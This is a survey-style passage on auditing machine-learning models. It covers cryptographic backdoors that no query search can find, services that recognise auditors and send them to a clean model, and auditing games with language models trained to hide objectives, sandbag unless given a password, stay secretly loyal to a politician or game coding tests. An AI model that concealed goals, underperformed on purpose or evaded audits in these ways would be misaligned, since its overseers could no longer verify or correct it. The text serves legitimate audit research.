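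Defending a class can still be easier than learning it. Christiano and colleagues give an artificial example that uses a random oracle, an idealised random function that every program can query, to define a class of $2^n$ functions. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and defence is trivial. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the oracle.

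Decision trees are a more natural example, and reading the program helps a great deal with them. Under the uniform distribution, the defender can run the suspicious input through the tree and check the depth of the leaf it reaches. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches depth $d_1$ in $f$ and $d_2$ in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(d_1+d_2)}$ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $d_1+d_2$ must be at least 40. Since $d_1$ is almost always below 20, $d_2$ is almost always above 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 20 or more, using one evaluation and no examples.

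No one has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest polynomial-size Boolean formulas as a candidate. These are hard to learn if RSA is secure, but no one knows whether a defender who can read a formula could recognise its triggers.

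## What an audit by queries alone can certify

If the supplier keeps the weights, the bank can still certify some claims about the loan classifier by querying it. The number of queries needed depends on whether a claim is about an average, a rare event or every possible input.

### Averages, rare events and every input

Suppose the bank wants to know how often the classifier makes mistakes on its own customers. It draws $n$ past applications at random, compares the classifier's answers with the correct ones, and finds an error rate of $\hat p$. Let $p$ be the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, gives

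$$\Pr[|\hat p-p|\ge t]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so the bank needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

For a margin of one percentage point, 18,445 queries are enough. The formula does not depend on the model's size, so the same number works for a decision tree with 20 leaves and a network with a trillion weights. The classifier does not have to be learnable either. If its answers came from a pseudorandom function, the bank could not predict any new answer, but it could still estimate the approval rate to within one point. The estimate holds only for the population from which the bank drew the applications.

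Rare behaviour takes more queries to detect. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of applications, $n$ random queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. This bound falls to 5% when $n=\ln 20/p$, or about $3/p$, so a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once takes about three million queries. A bank that makes three million random queries and never sees the behaviour can say with 95% confidence that it affects no more than about one application in a million.

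That still allows many exceptions. If applications are 128 bits long, one in a million possible applications is about $3\times10^{32}$ of them. For general models, no feasible number of queries can certify a claim such as "no application with a false address is ever approved", because any input the bank has not queried could be the exception, like the hidden password. The bank could certify such a claim if it knew that the classifier belonged to a class whose members can be identified exactly from queries, but it would have to take the supplier's word for that.

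### Accidental triggers and cryptographic ones

The figure of three million queries applies when the bank picks inputs at random, and it can often do better. Suppose the classifier goes wrong only when 20 yes-or-no fields have one particular combination of values, perhaps because the training data contained no such customers. Random applications would hit that combination about once in a million. But if the classifier returns a score that moves a little with each matching field, the bank can work out the combination in 21 queries, by querying one application and then flipping each of the 20 fields in turn to see which way the score moves.

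Knowledge of the subject can help too. If the bank suspects that the classifier has trouble with applicants who have just moved from abroad, it can query only applications of that kind. If 1% of them trigger the fault, 300 queries have a 95% chance of revealing it.

Neither method works against a signature backdoor. A signature with 511 correct bits out of 512 is as invalid as a random string, so the score does not change as the bank gets closer. The bank can't find a better population to sample from either, because any efficient method that produced a triggered input even once in a million attempts could also be used to forge signatures efficiently. The undetectability theorem therefore covers every efficient search, including methods nobody has invented yet. A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that the classifier has no accidental fault of the kind the bank looked for,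 but it is hardly any evidence that a supplier who knows some cryptography has not planted a backdoor.

### Auditing a property without recovering the program

Regulators often care about one property of a model, and measuring it can be much easier than recovering the program. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a regulator who wants to know the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between a lender's approval rates for two groups. The regulator can query the model on one random applicant from each group and record the difference between the two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over 18,445 such pairs estimates the gap to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This margin is twice the one for estimating a single group's approval rate from 18,445 applicants, because the differences have twice the range of single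 decisions.

Knowing the type of model sometimes allows a faster audit. Suppose the lender uses a linear classifier with $d$ features, and the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution that the regulator knows. After rescaling a group to a standard Gaussian, its approval rate depends only on the distance from the centre to the classifier's boundary. With two features, the regulator can use binary search to find where the boundary crosses each axis. If it crosses at 3 and 4, its distance from the centre is

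$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/3^2+1/4^2}}=2.4.$$

If the classifier rejects the applicant at the centre, it approves only those more than 2.4 standard deviations away in one direction, about 0.8% of the group.

This method finds the whole boundary, so it amounts to recovering the program, and the number of queries it needs grows with the number of features, $d$. Yan and Zhang prove that the minimum number of queries is the smaller of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the gap. With 10,000 features and a margin of five percentage points, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is only 400. Random sampling then needs far fewer queries, and the regulator learns very little about the 10,000 weights.

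However, the lender could change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains correct for every model in the class that agrees with the answers already given. Such an audit can require far more queries. For example, suppose one group has a million possible applicants, the lender always rejects members of the other group, and the class contains every way of deciding the million cases. About 30 random queries are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points, but the lender could then change its decision on every applicant the regulator did not query. To rule out an error of more than 25 points, the regulator must query at least half a million applicants.

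A manipulation-proof audit can still stop earlier than a recovery algorithm. The auditor tracks all the models that fit the answers and stops once they all have nearly the same gap, even if they disagree about many individual applicants. Yan and Zhang show that choosing the best queries is computationally intractable, but they give an approximate method that is efficient if the auditor can solve certain optimisation problems over the class.

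An audit can also reveal more about a model than its supplier wants. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the auditor see only the differences between decisions on applicants from different groups. The auditor uses these to learn a "bias probe", a function that predicts the differences, and can then report, for example, the incomes or ages at which the gap is widest. In experiments on three standard datasets, the method's estimates after 1,000 queries were generally more accurate than those from random sampling or from reconstructing the model. However, reconstruction was almost exact when it identified the true model among a finite list of candidates.

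Ajarra and Basu also prove that learning the differences between groups can be easier than learning the model. Linear classifiers can be hard to identify even with two features. If $m$ applicants lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. An auditor may therefore need $m$ queries to distinguish a classifier that rejects them all from one that approves a single applicant, and $m$ has no upper limit. They show that the corresponding number for comparisons between groups is finite in some cases.

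One nonzero answer would remove the supplier's protection if the auditor could choose its pairs freely. An answer of 0 does not show whether the classifier approved both applicants or rejected both, but an answer of 1 means that it approved the first and rejected the second. The auditor could then pair the approved applicant with anyone in the other group and work out that person's decision, so every further query would be as informative as a membership query. Ajarra and Basu prevent this by making the auditor draw its pairs from a distribution fixed in advance, but the supplier would have to enforce that rule.

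Deciding whether a given number of comparisons is enough to identify every model on a list is NP-complete, and so is the same problem for ordinary membership queries. But someone who wants to copy a model does not need the smallest possible set of queries.

The same work also considers a supplier that falsifies each answer with probability at most $p<1/2$. The auditor replaces each query with many queries about similar applicants and takes the most common answer. If $p=0.4$ and similar applicants always receive the same decisions, a 1,000-query audit at 95% confidence needs about 530 queries for each original query. In an experiment on criminal-justice data with this level of falsification, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee does not cover a supplier that always lies about one kind of applicant.

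### Checking the assumptions about the data

Many methods that recover programs from queries, such as Kushilevitz and Mansour's, guarantee accuracy only for uniformly random inputs. A cautious bank would want an algorithm that checked whether the inputs were uniformly random and returned no answer if they weren't.

Theorists call this testable learning. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and may also make membership queries. It must either output a program nearly as accurate as the best one in the class, or reject the data. It may not reject data that satisfy the assumption.

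Lange and Qiao (2025) prove in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that queries add little in this setting. If a testable learner with queries runs in time $t$, then some learner that uses only random examples and does not have to check the distribution runs in time polynomial in $t$. Both learners must handle functions that no program in the class matches exactly.

The proof uses the testable learner for a different task. Suppose someone has a list of uniformly random inputs with labels, and wants to know whether the labels come from a function in the class or from coin tosses. She has nobody to answer membership queries, but she can proceed as follows:

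1. She tosses a coin to choose a value $f(x)$ for each input on the list, and for any other input that the learner queries.
2. She discards every example whose label differs from $f(x)$, sets some of the others aside as a test, and gives the rest to the learner.
3. If the learner outputs a program that is wrong on about half of the test examples, she concludes that the labels are coin tosses. If it outputs an accurate program or rejects the data, she concludes that they come from a function in the class.

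If the labels are coin tosses, she discards each example with probability 1/2, whatever its input. The remaining inputs are still uniformly random, so the learner must not reject them, and no program can predict the test labels. If the labels come from a function $g$ in the class, the remaining examples are those on which $f$ and $g$ agree. Since $g$ fits them perfectly, the learner must output an accurate program, unless it detects that the inputs are no longer uniform and rejects them.

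The method works in both cases, even though the learner answered her own queries by tossing coins. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can distinguish a function in a class from coin tosses in this way can also learn the class from random examples.

Requiring a learner to be testable can make learning much slower. With queries and uniformly random inputs, learning a function that depends on only $k$ of its $n$ input bits takes time around $2^k$, multiplied by a polynomial in $n$. A testable learner needs time around $n^k$, even with queries, if finding sparse parities in noisy data is as hard as researchers believe. For $n=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, these times are about $10^3$ and $10^{30}$, ignoring the polynomial factor and the constants in the exponents.

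A bank that generates its own inputs avoids this problem because it knows their distribution. But it knows the distribution of its actual customers only from samples, so to get a guarantee for them it may have to give up either the speed of queries or the check.

### When the developer helps

An auditor needs far fewer evaluations if the developer cooperates, even if the auditor does not trust the developer. This matters when each evaluation is expensive, for example because an expert has to judge a language model's answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, give protocols in which the developer does most of the work. The developer claims that some rate, such as the error rate, equals $\sigma$. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within $\varepsilon_c$ of $\sigma$ and reject if it is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. The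 cost depends on the gap $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The auditor draws on the order of $1/g^2$ random inputs and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, evaluates the outputs and returns every result.
3. The auditor rejects if the average is too far from $\sigma$. Otherwise it picks on the order of $1/g$ of the inputs at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any result differs from the developer's.

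A developer that makes a false claim has to falsify some results to bring the average close enough to $\sigma$. With Couteau and colleagues' sample size, it must falsify more than a fraction $g/4$ of the results, so $k$ random checks all miss the falsified ones with probability at most $e^{-gk/4}$. For a gap of one percentage point and a 5% total risk of error, the developer evaluates about 351,000 inputs and the auditor evaluates 1,476. Without the developer's help, the auditor would need about 74,000 evaluations. The guarantee holds even if the developer has unlimited computing power. Couteau and colleagues also prove that the dependence of the number of evaluations on $g$ is the best possible for both sides.

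If the inputs come from a real population, the auditor must still collect around $1/g^2$ of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that interaction cannot avoid this unless the rate being estimated is close to 0 or 1. If the inputs are synthetic and come from a public generator, the auditor has to generate only about $1/g$ of them. A lottery held after the developer has fixed the model can supply the generator's random seeds. The developer then runs the model on one public set of inputs, and any number of auditors can check the results.

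The certificate applies to the synthetic population, and small differences between it and the real population can matter a lot for minorities. If the probability of every event differs by at most one percentage point between the two populations, the overall error rate also differs by at most one point. But Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the error rate for a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic population to differ by as much as 50 points.

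The protocols also allow for honest disagreements between the developer's judges and the auditor's, provided the average disagreement is less than half the gap. The protocols can certify accuracy, several measures of fairness, and robustness to random changes in the input, but not robustness to every change. A signature backdoor would not noticeably affect any of the rates they certify.

A proof of honest training, by contrast, can rule out a planted signature check. The supplier first publishes cryptographic commitments to the training data, the training program and the finished weights. These short strings fix the contents without revealing them. The supplier then proves that running the program on the data produces the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

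To exclude the random-feature backdoor as well, the proof must cover the random numbers used in training. The bank can help to choose them:

1. The supplier commits to the data, the program and a secret random string $r_1$.
2. The bank replies with its own random string $r_2$.
3. The supplier uses the exclusive-or of $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the seed for all the random numbers in training, and includes this step in its proof.

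If the bank chose $r_2$ at random, the seed is random too, whatever the supplier did. The supplier must fix $r_1$ before it sees $r_2$, because otherwise it could choose $r_1$ to produce any seed it liked. The bank must also count the attempts, or the supplier could blame a computer failure and start again until it got a seed that suited it.

A correct computation can still produce a bad model. If the agreed data contain examples that teach the classifier to respond to a trigger, training it honestly on them will create the backdoor. Couteau and colleagues make a similar point about proofs of evaluations, which developers can manipulate through their choice of data, metrics and training settings.

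### Whether the auditor is testing the right model

An audit by queries also assumes that the model being queried is the one that will decide real applications, and that the service treats auditors like other users. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A loan service could similarly detect an auditor's account, or the strange inputs that recovery algorithms use, and send those queries to a clean model. Making more such queries would not expose the switch, because the clean model would answer them too.

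The auditor can try to avoid recognition by using ordinary accounts and realistic applications, but this rules out many of the most informative queries. The protocol in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead audits answers that the service has already given. The developer commits to a model, and the verifier holds a hash of each query and its answer. Afterwards the developer proves that the gap in approval rates over these queries is below an agreed threshold. The developer cannot alter an answer, because it would no longer match its hash. This prevents the service from passing an audit of averages over past customers by recognizing the auditor, but it gives no information about inputs that nobody has submitted.

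### The dispute over access to weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than queries. Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, study its internal workings, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. The paper also argues that auditors should have information about how the developer built and tested the model, which would help them decide where to look. Auditors should also disclose how much access they had, it argues, so that readers can judge how far to trust a favourable result.

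The theorems on backdoors support part of this argument. Gradients make accidental faults easier to find but do not help anyone forge a signature. Reading the network itself reveals any signature check the supplier has not hidden.

Developers have serious reasons for withholding weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying for its training, remove its safeguards, or search it for private information from the training data, and the developer cannot undo a leak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, partly because it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Another advantage it lists is that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if auditors and customers get the same model.

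Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to address the security concern. For example, auditors could run their tools on the developer's computers, at a secure site and under contract, without taking a copy of the weights. This would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Such access would be easier to justify for checking a claim that the model contains no backdoor than for a routine check of an average, which needs only a few thousand queries. Trials have begun to measure how much auditors gain from such access in practice.

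## Experiments on audits with and without weights

A typical trial is an auditing game, in which some researchers plant a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Anthropic ran one with a language model it had trained to chase high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries did not.

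This result is consistent with the case for giving auditors the weights, but four teams is a small sample. The training data may also have helped more than the weights did. The game included no clean models, so it provides no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for inspecting the model's internals. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

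### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In a preprint, Sheshadri and colleagues describe a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model under test and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. They tested each tool in 896 runs, 16 per model.

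With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. It had a second language model write many different openings for a text, let the audited model continue them, and showed the agent the results. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used only inputs and outputs. All five tools that read or changed the model's internal activations did worse than these three. One of them pushed the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

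An auditor with the weights can make every query that an auditor without them can, so the low scores show that the agent used the extra access badly. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It also had trouble with simpler tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never used this option.

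To use the successful query tools, the auditor must control either the raw text that the model continues or the first words of its reply. A chat interface alone does not provide this control, and a supplier may not allow it.

Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. When they had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had received stricter training against confessing, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind is more like the models that auditors will have to examine in future.

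Every model in this test had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the test did not measure a false-alarm rate either. An auditor who made ten guesses, nine of them wrong, would have counted as successful.

### A game with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. One team prepared five language models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they could, on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives.

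The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled all three clean ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. This time they classified two of the five correctly.

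Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the clean models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. As with cleaning a classifier that may have a backdoor, removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. An auditor who only wants to measure a model's capabilities may not need to detect sandbagging.

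Taylor and colleagues do not estimate detection rates, because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game.

### A loyalty that few conversations reveal

In the preprint *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied what the auditors knew in advance. They used versions of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each had a harmful loyalty to one politician, which appeared only when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them. The auditors had black-box access and one of five levels of knowledge:

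1. They knew that models can have hidden objectives.
2. They also knew that models can be secretly loyal to someone.
3. They also knew the conditions under which the loyalty appeared, but not the politician.
4. They knew the politician, but not the conditions.
5. They knew both.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the model, such as asking it directly or supplying the first words of its answer. They collected 30 responses for each method, or 150 per model. The table gives the percentage of responses that revealed the loyalty.

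| Level of knowledge | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Untouched models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The zeros for the untouched models are less reassuring than they look. A response counted only if it matched the planted loyalty, and a person checked all 106 responses that a language model had flagged and rejected 35 of them. An auditor at level 1 would not know the loyalty, so they could not make this check and would have to interpret every vague confession themselves.

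Lamerton and Roger also ran an automated auditor called Petri, which holds longer conversations, 20 times for each model at each level. Up to level 4, its scores did not reliably separate the altered models from the untouched ones. At level 5, Petri's instructions described exactly what kind of user to play. Human readers then found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest altered models and in 50% with the middle one. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest untouched model, so extreme prompts can draw such replies from a model that has no loyalty.

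An auditor who suspects a particular politician therefore needs to compare the results with those for other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger asked the middle model level 5 questions, 18% of 50 responses revealed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor with no suspect would have to repeat the test for every plausible politician and condition. Testing 50 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

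The training data was much more revealing. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each of three sets of training data. It gave its highest rating for concern to 15 of the 300, and nine of those were planted. An auditor who could read those nine would have had a very good lead. This is one reason to suspect that the training data helped the successful teams in Anthropic's game.

### Small models that predict medical outcomes

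Queries work much better on models with a few dozen numerical or yes-or-no inputs, which are more like the bank's loan classifier. In the preprint *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. They trained another on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. Its estimate of these women's odds of dying was about a fifth of the correct value, so a true risk of 50% would appear as 17%.

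The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model with a tool for running calculations. The tool gave the auditor either the network's weights or only the network's predictions.

| Test | With weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Planted relationship found | 27 of 27 runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| False alarms on networks without one | 0 of 15 runs | 0 of 6 runs |
| Underestimated group found | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
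| False alarms on a network trained on correct records | 1 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |

The calculator made far more difference than the weights. When Astra had the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it found a planted interaction between two laboratory values in only three of six runs on networks with 3,457 weights. With the calculator, it succeeded every time on networks of up to 38,401 weights. These networks are tiny, and each combination of network and access had only three runs. A simple script that used only queries also found the underestimated group, in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

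In their second preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang describe a blinded test on models trained on data from real stroke patients. They trained eight models of four kinds, including neural networks and decision trees, and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports before the first run.

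Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24.

False alarms were common. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports across all the models, and 60% of these failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

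Further queries can rule out many of these reports. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so a bank could test only the first problem on each list. On the clean models, that problem passed the test in six of 24 runs, and some of those six may have been real faults that the model had learned in training.

### Trading access for queries or computing power

In a preprint, Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can substitute one resource for another. Their auditor is a small neural network, which they call a probe, trained to carry out one task. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries or examples it received, and how much of the audited model it could see, from the final answer back through the hidden layers. They ran each combination 64 times.

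One task was to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap between two groups. The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers and between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so the hidden layers provide little extra information.

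Access mattered more for detecting a dishonest supplier who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues tested the probe on 1,500 small classifiers and measured the probability that it ranked a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that saw only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Giving it the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69, which is still weak. An auditor with a copy of the weights would not need a probe, because she could run the query herself and compare the answers.

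The third task was to recognise lies by four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. A probe that used none of the models' hidden layers scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 labelled conversations. A probe that used one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With all the data and every layer they could use, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

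The models in the training examples had been instructed to lie, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned, in part, to recognise traces of those instructions. The probes also received only one question and one reply. An auditor able to make her own queries might catch such a lie by asking the same question without the instruction to deceive, because a false answer was labelled a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly.

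### Why the results differ

The size of the input space probably explains much of the difference between the medical models and the language models. The stroke models have 21 yes-or-no inputs and four numerical ones. A program can quickly check all 11,522 groups defined by the values of one, two or three of the yes-or-no inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess where to look.

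Astra also received a precise number for each query and could make thousands of queries in a single calculation. Its formulas for the stroke models accounted for about 98% of the variation in the models' scores, which left little room for the weights to improve them. Having the weights made almost no difference to the formula's accuracy for the two neural networks that Astra audited both with and without them.

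The planted flaws in the medical models also affected many ordinary patients. Women farmers over 65 were rare, but a random sample of 75 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one. Even rarer cases can be easy to find if a single input controls them. One flaw in the stroke models reversed the effect of being unconscious and changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but Astra found it in all three runs.

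Sheshadri and colleagues' results show a similar pattern within one set of language models. Using conversation alone, their agent noticed in 60 of 64 runs that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals. It rarely found a behaviour that appeared only with Anthropic's researchers, whom the model always praised. One tool helped by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with milder training against confessing. None of the tools that used activations helped.

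However, a visible effect is not always enough. The sandbagging models did badly on ordinary test questions, but a model that was simply less capable would too.

Prior knowledge can make up for a large input space. Lamerton and Roger's auditors made no progress until they knew the politician's name, even when they knew the conditions that triggered the loyalty. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw to look for in the stroke models, and Liu and Yang point out that their test does not show how well Astra would do without that hint.

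None of the researchers hid a planted behaviour cryptographically, so these trials test current auditing methods, not the theorems on undetectable backdoors. Given a description of the right kind of user, Petri could trigger the planted loyalty in about half of its conversations, but an auditor could not trigger a signature backdoor even with a full description of it.
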